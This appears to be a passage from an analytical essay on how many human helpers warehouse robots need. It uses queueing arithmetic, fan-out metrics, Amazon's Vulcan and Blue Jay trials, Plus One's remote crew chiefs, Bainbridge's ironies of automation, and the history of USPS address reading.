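The first expression is the most machines the repairers can keep running if they are never idle. The second is the number that would be running if repair of every broken machine started immediately. For the fifty robots, these limits are 60 and about 49. The actual average is 47, so waiting for repair keeps about two more robots out of service.

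In a very large fleet, the average comes close to the limit, and the cheapest arrangement uses λ/(λ + μ) repairers per robot. With one failure per robot per hour (λ = 1) and sixty repairs per repairer per hour (μ = 60), that is one repairer for every 61 robots. So beyond a certain size, doubling the number of robots almost exactly doubles the number of repairers needed.

In 1970 David Levhari and Eytan Sheshinski calculated examples in which doubling both machines and repairers doubled output to within 1.5%. As Crampes and Renault recount, Kenneth Arrow joined them two years later to prove the result for large fleets. This surprised some economists because William Feller's 1957 probability textbook had suggested that larger groups would need proportionally fewer repairers, as chance fluctuations even out. Feller's point still matters for small groups, where one repairer may spend most of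 the day waiting.

### Robots per person

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define "fan-out" as the number of robots one person can operate at once. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time. Fan-out is the sum of the two divided by interaction time. A robot that runs for 60 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 61, the same number that the repair model gives for a very large fleet. This is an upper limit, and a person looking after 61 such robots would always be behind.

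Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested a close variant, the time a robot stays active divided by interaction time. Eight people raced to find targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots, which was more than they could use. Fan-out was measured as the average number of robots in motion. It was 1.5 for the simplest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. When obstacles covered 22% of the maze instead of 35%, fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.1. Reducing the obstacles therefore raised fan-out by slightly more, in proportion, than replacing bouncing robots with planning ones.

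Fan-out can mislead as a measure of labour saved. Slowing a robot down raises fan-out because the robot needs help less often, but the robot also does less work. In another of Olsen and Wood's tests, people kept 1.6 fast robots moving, or 4.4 robots of the same type at a fifth of the speed. Human minutes per thousand items would be a better measure for a warehouse manager.

The experiments also suggest that k rises as each person gets more robots. The computed effort per interaction was 39% higher with the slow robots than with the fast ones, although the controls were identical. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the time people spend watching for trouble and recalling what each robot was doing. They couldn't observe thinking time directly, so they inferred the effort from the fan-out equation, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain. If the effect holds in warehouses, a helper with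 fifty robots will take longer over each call than one with ten.

### Pooling helpers across sites

The attendant at the small site with ten reliable robots is idle for 59 minutes of every hour. Fifty such sites employ fifty attendants to do a total of 50 minutes of work an hour. If people can help the robots over a network, one office could serve all 500. A single helper there would be busy most of the time, and robots would wait an average of about four and a half minutes for help. With two helpers, the average wait falls to around 13 seconds, so two people could replace the fifty attendants without any improvement in the robots.

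The saving comes almost entirely from reduced idle time. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) calculate that driverless cars in Los Angeles would need only 1.8 times as many remote helpers as those in Minneapolis, even though people drive a little over twice as many miles in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles helpers would be busy 84% of the time, compared with 75% in Minneapolis.

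Their explanation uses a common rule of thumb in queueing theory. A centre needs enough people for the average workload plus a safety margin, and the margin grows only with the square root of the workload. If the margin is twice the square root, a centre with enough work to fill one person's time needs three people, a centre with enough for 100 needs 120, and a centre with enough for 10,000 needs 10,200. The first few sites that join a pool therefore save a great deal, while large centres gain little by growing further, which fits Crampes and Renault's result. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already operates at a scale where pooling matters. It has about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

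Pooling works less well if many machines need help at once. A network failure can stop every robot in a building, and a delivery of cartons with misprinted labels can send hundreds of items to people within minutes. Daw and colleagues show that if calls arrive in large batches, doubling the size of the batches doubles the number of helpers needed. A centre that plans only for the average number of calls per hour will have too few people. Pooling also doesn't help with exceptions that someone must fix by hand, such as a bottle leaking on the floor.

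### Stoppages along a line

So far we have assumed that a stopped robot holds up only its own work, but many warehouse machines are connected, and a stoppage at one can halt the rest. Suppose a parcel passes through ten stages, each of which runs 99% of the time. If the stages fail independently and the line moves only when all of them work, the line runs about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Each stage is stopped for an average of 36 seconds an hour, and the line for nearly six minutes. To keep the line running 99% of the time, each stage would have to run 99.9% of the time.

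If people work at some of the stages, they wait too. A jam that takes one person a minute to clear may keep ten packers waiting for that minute, which uses eleven minutes of human time in total. k includes that time only if someone records it. Stages that share a cause of failure, such as a power supply, do somewhat better than the multiplication suggests because their stoppages overlap, but they also all need help at the same time.

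Peak season, the weeks before Christmas for most online shops, makes these problems worse. More items produce more exceptions even if q stays the same, and q may rise too, since seasonal goods bring new packaging and fuller storage leaves robots less room. Waiting times grow faster than the number of calls. If each of the fifty robots calls every 50 minutes instead of every 60, calls become a fifth more frequent, but the average wait rises from 2.8 minutes to 4.9. A warehouse with slack can catch up in the next quiet hour, but at peak there may be none before the trucks leave.

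Shaun Edwards, the chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, describes the same pattern in RoboticsTomorrow's *Peak Season is the Lie Detector for Warehouse Robotics* (2026). Staff can normally absorb missed barcode reads and brief communication delays, but at peak volume these build up into queues and missed deadlines. In a small trial, people can deal with every anomaly as it comes, while at peak, Edwards writes, exception handling "becomes a labor model". His company sells robots with human back-up, so he has a commercial interest in the point, and he gives no figures, but his account agrees with the queueing arithmetic. It means that a warehouse has to plan its staff for the worst weeks of the year, either by keeping extra people or by hiring temporary ones.

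### What buffers, retries and spare machines cost

A warehouse engineer would object that the 90% figure is too pessimistic for a well-designed building, where lines are built so that not every small fault stops everything. Buffers between stages, which are stretches of conveyor or shelving where items can wait, let the next stage keep working while the previous one is down. Robots retry failed grasps, and spare machines take over from broken ones. With enough of these safeguards, most stoppages never reach the end of the line.

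The objection is right about stoppages, but buffers take up floor space and delay items. On a line that moves 1,000 items an hour, a buffer that covers five minutes has to hold about 83 items. Nine such buffers between ten stages hold 750 items and add 45 minutes to each item's journey. After a five-minute stoppage, the buffer also has to refill, which takes 50 minutes if the earlier stages can run 10% faster than normal. At peak, when those stages are already running at full speed, the buffer doesn't refill, and the next fault stops the later stages too.

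Retries use up machine time. For Amazon's stowing robots, attempts that failed harmlessly took up about an eighth of the time spent stowing, so the company needs more robots for the same output. A retry can also turn a harmless failure into a dropped item, which does need a person to step in.

Crampes and Renault's model gives the number of spare machines and repairers a site needs. If a machine runs for 100 hours on average and then takes a repairer ten hours to fix, a large site that wants 100 machines working at any time has to install about 110 and employ ten repairers around the clock. The site still needs those ten repairers however many spares it buys. For the robots that need a minute of help an hour, fewer than two spares per hundred are enough, so spares work well for short, frequent faults.

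Of these measures, only a successful retry removes the exception itself. A spare robot keeps orders moving, but someone still has to repair the broken one. Buffers and spares mainly change how soon that person must come. If a stopped robot can wait an hour, one technician can serve several buildings or deal with ten faults in a single round, and a small site no longer needs its own attendant.

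## Who handles the exceptions

Warehouses divide work between people and robots in four main ways. People can screen goods before the robot gets them, do a different part of the same task, send the robot instructions over a network when it gets stuck, or walk over and fix the problem by hand. Large warehouses combine several of these. The arrangement affects how long an exception takes to resolve, whether the helper has to be on site, and how much training they need.

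### Screening goods before the robot

The screener at Amazon's stowing robots feeds three of them and holds back liquids and open boxes. The job requires roughly the same knowledge as ordinary stowing, so it probably pays about the same. Amazon's fulfilment and operations jobs pay an average of $22 an hour across the United States, according to *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*, a report by the radio station WHYY on the company's centre in Wilmington, Delaware.

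Goods can also go to a person because of their size. At PIT9, an automated Amazon sorting centre near Pittsburgh, people scan odd-sized boxes while machines sort most of the rest. A freelance journalist who took a seasonal job there describes the work in Truthdig's *Warehouse Diaries*.

Screening takes little effort because the worker already has the item in hand. Setting aside an open box takes a moment, but clearing its contents off the robots' floor takes much longer. However, a screening rule can outlast the reason for it. If engineers improve the robot's grip but the rule still excludes bottles, people keep stowing bottles, and nobody learns that the robot could handle them.

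### Sharing one task

Workers no longer had to walk the warehouse once Amazon's drive robots did it for them, but they still had to reach and crouch. Melonee Wise, who ran the robot maker Fetch Robotics, complained to Fortune (2019) that Amazon's system forced "un-ergonomic moves" on its workers.

Amazon now wants to divide stowing between robots and people by shelf height. *Amazon's Vulcan robot uses force sensing to stow items* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, wants Vulcan to fill a pod's upper rows while people fill the middle ones. The middle rows are in what Amazon calls the "power zone", between mid-thigh and mid-chest. In *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, an account of an Amazon event in October 2025, Church writes that robots would also fill the lower shelves.

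Under this split, the height of the compartment determines whether a person or a robot stows the item. People stow as before, but with less climbing and crouching, and need no new skills. They can also handle the items a robot rejects between their other tasks, so nobody has to stand idle in case a robot fails. The published accounts don't include the number of robots working alongside each person who stows by hand.

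Amazon's Vulcan robot could have stowed most of the items that people put on the middle shelves, so those items are not exceptions. People stow them because they are quickest there. Amazon might keep people on those shelves even if Vulcan never dropped anything, so the number of people still stowing is a poor guide to how often the robots fail.

At Wilmington, people and robots both sort parcels, and the split depends on volume. About two dozen robotic arms lift parcels onto small drives. When the arms reach full capacity, usually in busy shopping seasons, the site opens extra stations where people do the same job by hand. WHYY reports that robots sort about 80% of the parcels on average. More arms could presumably sort many of the other 20%, so that figure doesn't measure the share of parcels that are exceptions.

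### Answering a robot's question from a distance

Some exceptions need a person to look at them but not to handle anything. Plus One Robotics has people resolve these through a web page. *Robots Work, People Rule*, a paper from around 2022 by three of the company's engineers, Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, explains how the system works and reports on an early installation.

The robot finds objects in a camera image and chooses one to pick up. If the pick fails, the software sends a request to a queue. A remote worker, whom Plus One calls a crew chief, sees the same image as the robot and clicks on the best object to pick. The robot tries that one and then carries on by itself. The crew chief can also step in without a request. The company says the robot resumes working on its own within five to six seconds, whereas sending someone to the machine can take minutes.

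The installation ran for 15 weeks on a customer's real goods. About 23,000 of roughly 36,000 pick cycles (64%) triggered a request for human help. The vendor reported these figures itself and they cover a single site, but it was unusually frank. Suay and colleagues blame the requests on the difference between the warehouse's goods and the roughly 9,000 images they had used to train the robot's vision model. The model's precision, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 on images like its training images and 0.58 on images from the warehouse. Retraining it with the crew chiefs' answers raised its precision on warehouse images to 0.82. The engineers don't report how often the retrained robot needed help.

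Answering 23,000 requests remotely, at five and a half seconds each, takes about 35 hours. A two-minute visit to the robot for each request would have taken about 770 hours. Remote help makes it practical for a warehouse to run a robot that needs assistance with most of its picks.

The robot may still have saved little labour. If a person can move a parcel by hand in six seconds, answering a request takes almost as long as doing the work, so k is about 0.9. An exception share of 64% then leaves people with nearly 60% of the original work, before counting any upkeep. The main gain would be that the person can work remotely and help other warehouses too.

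Plus One wants each crew chief to direct as many robots as possible, but its engineers don't say how many that is. The number depends on how often the robots need help. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour and needs help with 64% of them takes up 35 minutes of a crew chief's time each hour, so one person couldn't keep up with two. If it needs help with 5%, it takes up less than three minutes, and one person could cover at most 21 robots, or fewer in practice because requests bunch together. By comparison, Waymo has about one assistant on duty for every 43 driverless taxis.

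Clicking on a parcel takes little training, but other remote jobs seem to need more. Some Amazon workers now monitor robots from remote offices for 2.5 times their previous wage, according to *Automation reaches new heights at the 2.5-million-square-foot Shreveport facility*, by the Louisiana radio station 710 KEEL. Someone who had earned the average $22 an hour would now earn $55, which suggests specialist work.

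### Clearing jams and repairing machines

When a parcel falls or a belt stops, someone has to go there. At Amazon, floor staff get the goods moving again and technicians repair the machines.

*Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a Business Insider visit to Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California. Staff there monitor the robots, clear stoppages and check that goods go through correctly. They also step in when an item is damaged, has the wrong label, lacks the right information or is in the wrong place. Some of these faults begin with a supplier or another worker, so a better robot arm wouldn't prevent them.

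A worker may only need to steer a stopped drive. At the Mt. Juliet warehouse in Tennessee, reporters saw a worker use a joystick to move one that had stopped working properly. Del Rey (2024), in *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout*, adds that the tour started late because staff were repairing a robotic system. Dent (2026), in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, reports that the newest version of Proteus, the robot that takes carts to the loading dock, accepts instructions in plain language. Staff should therefore need less training to redirect it, provided it can still move.

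The clearest account of floor work comes from the Truthdig writer, who was a "jam breaker" at PIT9. The writer stood alone on a platform above the sorting floor, where parcels came out onto a moving belt. When parcels were too close together, the belt stopped briefly, reversed and tipped them into a bin. After an hour of looking at a phone, the writer worked out that the job was probably to put them back on the belt, and began doing so.

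Later that night the belt stopped completely. Parcels backed up until even the people unloading the truck had nothing to do. After more than 15 minutes, an assistant arrived and told the writer to press "RESET" and "START", which got the belt moving again. Pressing the buttons took seconds, so nearly all of the lost working time came from other people waiting.

Technicians do very different work. At Shreveport they trace electrical and mechanical faults in belts, motors, relays and light sensors, and service machines before they fail. Their shifts last up to 12 hours. Amazon's *Senior Mechatronics & Robotics Technician* advert also lists leading and training a team and planning emergency repairs to critical equipment. Senior technicians record the labour hours and parts used on each job, so Amazon collects much of the data needed to measure upkeep.

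Public figures don't show how many robots each of these workers looks after. Wilmington has about 6,000 robots and about 4,500 people inside at any one time, but most of those people pick, pack or load, and the figures don't give a separate count of those who keep the robots running.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human operators who stand by more important while leaving them less able to cope. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

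Bainbridge reasoned that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the ones they don't. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. But people who rarely control a process by hand lose their skill at it and forget knowledge they seldom use. Someone who takes over suddenly also has to work out what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out.

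Watching is difficult too. Experiments had shown that even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job. She suggested simulators, or a short period of manual control in every shift. She also warned that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience.

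Warehouses fit the start of this argument, since people there handle the cases that engineers couldn't automate, but those cases are often hard only for machines. A crew chief who picks out the top parcel in a photograph uses an ability that people exercise all day outside work and are unlikely to lose. The manual sorting stations at Wilmington also need little skill. If the robotic arms there broke down in December, the main problem would probably be finding enough workers, and their lack of recent practice would matter much less.

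The jam at PIT9 supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. Pressing two buttons is hardly a skill that decays, but the line stood still because the writer beside it had never learned which ones to press. The writer had also spent much of the shift looking at a phone, which fits Bainbridge's point about attention. So people can be unready even for a very easy task. A few minutes of instruction would have been enough here, though, far less than control room operators need.

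Bainbridge's argument applies better to the technicians. They have to diagnose varied faults, often in a machine they weren't watching when it failed. Amazon requires its Shreveport technicians to have either at least two years' experience with automated conveyors or a certificate from its own apprenticeship. Lack of practice should be less of a problem than in the control rooms she wrote about, because a building with thousands of robots needs plenty of repairs, and routine servicing keeps technicians familiar with the machines. It could become a problem at small sites or as faults become rarer, though having one team serve several buildings would help.

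Bainbridge's worry about the next generation also seems less serious here. Picking doesn't teach people to read electrical diagrams, so the loss of picking jobs doesn't cut off the supply of technicians.

These differences in skill affect which jobs a warehouse can cut most easily. Temporary staff can handle easy exceptions, and a remote office can handle those that need only a decision, so the warehouse doesn't have to keep experienced workers for them. Difficult repairs require technicians who take years to train, and a shortage of them could slow the spread of robots even if the robots worked well.

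### Better jobs, or fewer and faster ones

Amazon's view is that automation improves the jobs that remain. Ken Jones, who manages the Wilmington centre, told WHYY that the work has moved from lifting to keeping the robots running and inspecting quality. Amazon says its most automated centres need 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering, and that its robotics apprenticeship pays up to 40% more than entry-level work. The available figures support part of this:

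| Job at Amazon | Preparation | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Average US fulfilment or operations job | Varies | $22 |
| Seasonal jam breaker, PIT9 | Two half-shifts of videos | $23 |
| Robotics technician, Shreveport | Two years' experience or an apprenticeship | $29–30 |

A technician at Shreveport starts at about a third above average pay, but the jam breaker earns almost exactly the average. Handling exceptions therefore seems to pay better only when it requires a scarce skill.

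Critics reply that there are few of these better jobs. Stenlund reports that Mohammed Khan, a manager at Tracy, says one Robin arm sorts about as much as two to seven people. Those people can't all become its attendants. Church asked Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, how ten people replaced by one robot could all manage it. Brady answered that robots let a building hold perhaps 40% more stock, which brings in more orders and so more work. He said the ten could monitor the flow of goods or deal with a syrup spill, but he wouldn't guarantee that no jobs would be lost.

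Brady's answer depends on demand growing quickly enough, because the extra technical jobs can't replace all the jobs the robots eliminate. A hypothetical warehouse might need 3,000 people, including 150 technicians, without its newest robots. A 30% increase in technicians adds 45 skilled jobs. If the robots cut the total workforce by a quarter, as they did at Shreveport according to internal documents quoted in the San Juan Daily Star, the warehouse employs 750 fewer people overall. If it started with 300 technicians instead of 150, the same 30% increase would add only 90 skilled jobs.

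The other criticism is that robots make people work faster, and the evidence supports this for pickers. When Amazon introduced the drives at Tracy, a worker told AP in *Amazon's New Robot Army Is Ready To Ship* that employees picked two to three times faster and that the job had become much easier. But Del Rey notes that Amazon then expected more picks an hour, and that the extra repetition can cause strains.

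At PIT9 the complaint is almost the reverse. The Truthdig writer had earlier worked at PIT5, an older centre nearby where people did all the sorting and software flagged anyone who stood idle for more than a few minutes. At PIT9 managers said "your time is your own", and workers spent most of a shift waiting. The writer objects that the job teaches nothing, so Amazon can replace anyone who does it, and that it demands too little for workers to bother organising. According to a logistics consultant, PIT9 handles about 80% more parcels than PIT5 with roughly 70% of the staff. This is one seasonal worker's experience, but the queueing arithmetic also predicts long waits for people who stand by in case a machine stops.

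Robots seem to speed up the work of people who are a step in the line, such as pickers, and to leave people who wait for failures with little to do. Remote help could make the second kind of job more like the first. A crew chief who serves one robot mostly waits, but one who serves twenty may face a new image every few seconds. Plus One says it aims to give each crew chief as many robots as possible.

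## How fast exceptions shrink

Exceptions can become rarer when a robot learns to handle cases it used to fail on, usually by training on records of earlier attempts, or when engineers redesign the tools, containers or building so that the difficult cases no longer arise. Learning usually brings gradual gains, while a redesign can end a whole type of exception as soon as a company installs it. The premise that exceptions shrink slowly should therefore be tested separately for learning and redesign.

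### From contest shelves to live warehouses

In the first of Amazon's annual robotics contests, which ran from 2015 to 2017, robots had to pick items from a warehouse shelf without human help. Correll, Romano and Wurman surveyed the 26 teams and concluded that robotics was mature enough for companies to explore automating simple warehouse tasks (*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, 2016).

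Team Delft's robot, which won the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge, handled about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person. According to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016), faster motions and processing could probably have made the robot 50% quicker, which is still well under half of human speed. The paper describes handling varied objects in cluttered spaces as an open problem.

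In a 2017 competition, each robot had 15 minutes to move ten of 32 items from a container into three boxes. Half of the items came from a set of 40 that the teams had received in advance, and the teams saw the other half only 45 minutes before their run. The winner succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt, according to *Vulcan Pick* by Park, Kulick and colleagues.

Park and colleagues built the picking version of Vulcan, which Amazon tested in a working warehouse from October 2024. In early 2025 it failed in 9.1% of its attempts to extract an item, compared with 28% for the contest winner. The failure rate thus fell by about 14% a year.

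The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The contests used tens of products, while a single Amazon building stocks millions, and its pods have elastic bands and a raised lip at the front of each compartment. Hudson and colleagues, who built the stowing version, note that the contests didn't require robots to avoid drops and damage, as warehouses do. These differences mean the robots improved by more than 14% a year. But Amazon's software kept many difficult items away from the picking arm, so the arm's success rate is higher than it would be on all goods.

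The trial was also small. One station ran for about six hours on weekdays and received just over 12,000 requests in six months, or about 15 an hour. At first, calibration errors, software communication failures and damaged suction cups interrupted the work. The team gradually fixed these, and from January to March 2025 system faults stopped only 41 of 6,561 requests. So some exceptions disappear within months because they come from faults in a new machine that engineers can find and repair one by one.

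### Sending difficult items to people in advance

Amazon's warehouses already had camera towers that photograph the contents of pods to track stock. Park and colleagues used these pictures to decide which requests to send to the robot. An item qualifies only if the software can identify it, no other item blocks it, there is room to lift it over the lip, and a suction cup can hold it. Requests for all other items go to people.

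Before the team introduced this check, the robot gave up on more than 60% of requests after the pod had arrived. Afterwards it gave up on fewer than 20%. The drives made far fewer wasted trips, but a person still had to pick the items that the check turned away. Most of the improvement therefore came from catching exceptions earlier rather than eliminating them.

The robot refused another 8% of requests because it found no way to grip the item without a collision, 7% because the item lay under or behind others, and 3% because the software couldn't identify the item with enough confidence. More training may help with identification, but reaching an item behind others requires a different tool or a tidier compartment.

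Park and colleagues describe a system that can take up to 80% of customer requests. In early 2025 it completed 71.5% of those it received. If it received the full 80%, it would complete about 57 of every 100 customer requests, and people would pick the other 43.

The team plans to relax the check as the robot improves. The robot's success rate could then stay near 90% for years while exceptions became steadily rarer, because the check would let through harder items after each improvement.

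### How failures become training data

For each attempt, a robot can record the camera images, the move it tried and whether the move worked. Engineers train a model on these records to predict each possible move's chance of success, and the robot chooses the move with the highest chance. Robin, the arm that loads parcels onto drives, learned this way.

Some failures are easy to record automatically. If the stowing robot pushes items aside and makes too little room, its sensors measure how much room it made. Hudson and colleagues used these measurements, with no hand labeling, to train a model that estimates free space from a picture and a description of the items. In tests on past data, the model's typical error was about 2.5 cm, compared with 4 cm for the existing method.

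Drops and damage are harder to record. Human observers checked whether the stowing robot had dropped or broken anything, and Park and colleagues labelled every pick attempt by hand. A robot can often learn with little extra effort from a harmless failure, which it would have retried anyway, but people may have to label the failures that create work for them. Wang and colleagues designed their method for picking loose items to learn from records in which few outcomes are labelled.

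### The shortage of rare failures

A fleet produces far more data on common failures than on the rarest ones. At six million parcels a day, Robin's arms would fail roughly 400,000 times a day, even with the trained model. In Vulcan's 5,157 extraction attempts, the arm failed to get the item out 308 times, pulled out extra items 121 times, took the wrong item 16 times and damaged something seven times.

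At those rates, engineers would need about 17,000 attempts to collect 1,000 missed picks, but about 740,000 to collect 1,000 cases of damage. A single station at the trial's pace would take around 36 years to make 740,000 attempts, while a thousand stations would take about two weeks. A large fleet can therefore collect data on rare failures that no single laboratory could.

Failures in the same rare category may have little in common. In some cases of damage, the hook that moves the elastic bands crushed an item. In others, a box hung from the suction cup until its lid came open. The arm sometimes took the wrong item because a compartment held nearly identical packages, such as black and white versions of the same earbuds. A thousand cases of damage might include only a few with any one cause, and new products keep adding causes.

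Park and colleagues improved their robot by repeatedly fixing whichever failure was most common. This worked well while a few causes accounted for many failures, but they expected it to become less efficient as the remaining causes grew more specialised. Their forecast supports the premise that exceptions shrink slowly, and it comes from engineers who were close to that stage. However, they don't estimate how large the slowdown would be.

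The team is also exploring models that learn the robot's movements directly, as an alternative to writing them by hand. In early tests on a real robot, models trained in simulation succeeded about as often as the hand-written movements. The team can also reproduce a real failure in simulation and, if the simulation is accurate enough, generate as much training data from that one failure as the model needs. But engineers can't easily tell why such a model fails, and retraining it on one problem may make it worse at others.

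The improvements that Amazon's engineers have published so far are useful but moderate:

| Improvement | Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model ranks Robin's picks (Li and colleagues, 2023) | Failed picks | 7.7% | 6.3% | 19% |
| Trained model adjusts each pick (Li and colleagues, 2025) | Missed picks | 2.2% | 1.8% | 19% |
| Vulcan watches the item as it pulls (Park and colleagues) | Failed extractions | 13.8% | 9.1% | 34% |

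Vulcan's gain came from a camera on the arm that tracks the items during the pick. If the suction cup loses its grip, the arm finds the item and tries again. If a neighbouring item starts to slide out too, the arm pauses and pushes both back.

If each improvement removes a fifth of the remaining failures, a company needs about ten of them to cut failures by 90%. That could take many years even if the tenth improvement worked as well as the first.

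### Vulcan's rollout

By May 2025 Vulcan's stowing robots had stowed more than 500,000 items, which Amazon's staff do in about 20 minutes. Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics told Digital Commerce 360 that the company wanted to extend the technology across its network. Hogg (2025) reported in Fortune that Amazon planned to install it at more sites in the United States and Germany in 2026 and then worldwide.

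Progress since then looks slower than planned. In June 2026, FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* listed Spokane and Hamburg as Vulcan's existing sites and reported that others would follow. In October, InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) listed the same two sites and put the larger expansion in 2027. Supply Chain Dive expects large-scale deployment of Amazon's newest robots to take years. Amazon may have installed Vulcan elsewhere without announcing it, but it is clearly not yet standard in the company's warehouses.

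Amazon's drive robots spread much faster than Vulcan. In 2017 the company put its new Hercules model into six European sites within three months, according to 虎嗅网. Hercules needs a flat, marked floor and a standard pod, which are much the same in every building, whereas Vulcan has to handle whatever people have put into each compartment.

The arms that Amazon is adding fastest may also work in easier surroundings. Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told investors in July 2026 that the company expected to more than double its fleet of arms "like Cardinal and Sparrow" that year, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. Cardinal handles sealed parcels and Sparrow picks from open containers, so neither has to reach past elastic bands into a crowded shelf.

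### General-purpose robots and humanoids

General-purpose AI models might reduce the need for failure data from each new task, because a robot could draw on what the model had learned elsewhere. Sparrow already uses such a model to handle varied products, but Amazon has not publicly reported how the model affects the number of exceptions.

Some companies combine such models with humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape that can in principle work in buildings designed for people. One of the longer-running deployments has the narrow task of moving totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. Digit had worked at the warehouse for about a year and a half, so it averaged roughly 200 totes a day. The total doesn't show how often people had to help.

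Digit's work also depends on standard containers. A tote has a known size and shape, so a robot can carry it without identifying the shampoo or books inside. A humanoid that moves totes reliably may still be unable to pick loose items from a pod.

### Changing the task instead of the robot

Amazon's drives avoid most of the difficulties of carrying because the company gave them uniform pods and a marked, fenced floor. Engineers also adapted the robot's surroundings, on a smaller scale, in Vulcan's picking station. In early versions, items often shot out of the compartment and fell on the floor. The team put a conveyor just below the compartment to catch them, instead of adding fingers to the gripper or making the arm's movements gentler. In the trial, items missed the conveyor in only 20 of 5,157 attempts. The conveyor also saved time because the arm no longer had to carry each item to a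 container.

When the arm drags out a second item, the conveyor prevents serious damage, but the extra item still has to go back into storage. Park and colleagues want to stop items from falling out.

They have also tested a new tool for items that show only a narrow edge, such as a book with its spine facing out. The current suction cup often can't hold such a small surface. The new tool is a thin blade with suction holes that slides between items and grips one by its side. If it works, it should reduce both missed picks and refusals. More training with the current cup might achieve little, because the exposed surface would be just as small.

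One robot can also prevent exceptions for another. Vulcan's stowing version follows rules to keep every item in a compartment visible from the front, avoid putting one item behind another, and turn books so their titles face outwards. These rules make later picking easier for people and robots. They should also reduce the number of hidden items that the picking arm has to skip, provided the people who stow by hand follow similar rules.

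Changing the storage container can remove more exceptions at once. Sequoia, a storage system that Amazon started using in Houston in 2023, keeps goods in rigid, open-topped totes. No bands cover the opening, and an arm can lift an item straight up while gravity holds the other items down. In a pod, the arm has to pull sideways, so friction can drag other items out too. Atoms Frontier's *The Box Does Half the Picking* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that a better container matters more than a better arm.

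The argument is convincing for exceptions caused by the pod itself, such as caught bands and blocked exits, but other exceptions remain. The arm that Wang and colleagues studied also picked from totes, and it still dropped items and sometimes lifted two at once.

Ocado, a British online grocer, designed its entire storage area around containers. Atoms Frontier describes how it stacks them 21 deep in a grid, with thousands of robots running across the top. If an ordered item is at the bottom of a stack, the robots dig it out. A buried item can be an exception in a pod because the arm has to refuse it, but Ocado's robots retrieve buried items routinely.

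### Why existing buildings are hard to change

A company can design a new warehouse around its robots, but robots added to an older one have to fit the building. Ceiling height and floor strength limited the size of Vulcan's stowing robot. The picking station takes up the same space as a manual one and uses existing cameras. Designing the robots this way makes them easier to install but leaves the pods, bands and crowded compartments in place.

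Replacing the pods would be far more disruptive. Staff would have to move the stock into new containers, and engineers would have to rebuild the work stations and connect them to different software. Amazon would have to keep shipping orders from the building during the work or close it for a time. Vulcan is largely a way to avoid this, because Amazon needs robots with a sense of touch only where it keeps the old pods.

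Amazon is pursuing both approaches. It plans to extend the eight robot systems at its new Shreveport centre to existing sites, and Olsavsky told investors that it was already fitting older buildings with its latest technology. In Europe it has committed more than €10 billion to modernising its network. The plan includes STARK, a robot that lifts and carries full totes. Amazon first tried it in Barcelona and intends to have it at 15 sites by 2027. Even with that budget, the company is converting its network over several years.

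### Blue Jay

Redesigns can also fail. Blue Jay combined three robotic stations into one, where several arms would pick, stow and consolidate goods. Amazon developed it in just over a year by testing dozens of prototypes in simulation, while earlier arms had taken three years or more. When Greenawalt presented it in October 2025, Amazon was testing it at a site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75% of the types of items the company stores. In February 2026 Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

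The note doesn't give a reason. Blue Jay may have needed too much human help, but it may also have been too expensive, too slow or too hard to fit into other buildings. The 75% figure is a share of product types, so it doesn't show which of these was the cause. Combining the stations may also have allowed a jam in one arm to stop all three functions, but Amazon hasn't confirmed that this happened.

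Blue Jay is therefore weak evidence that exceptions cause robots to fail, but it does show the limits of fast development. Simulation shortened the design stage by about two-thirds, yet Amazon still had to run the system in a real warehouse before it could decide whether to keep it.

### Reading addresses on US mail

Mail sorting has a much longer record than robotic picking. In the early 1990s, the US Postal Service's machines could read most printed addresses but few handwritten ones. When a machine couldn't read an envelope, it sent a picture to a remote encoding centre, where a clerk typed enough of the address for a computer to find the code. Another machine printed a barcode on the envelope, and the letter went back to automatic sorting. The clerks did much the same job as Plus One's crew chiefs, who look at a picture and choose parcels for robots.

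The Postal Service had 55 of these centres at the peak in the late 1990s and two by 2013, an average decline of about 19% a year. Much of the decline came from software that could read handwriting, which researchers at the University at Buffalo helped develop. By the early 2010s, machines could read more than 90% of handwritten addresses.

Changes to the mail itself also helped. The Post Office had introduced ZIP codes in 1963, which gave machines a short number to read. Later, it offered discounts to businesses that printed barcodes on their mail, which let machines sort it without reading the address.

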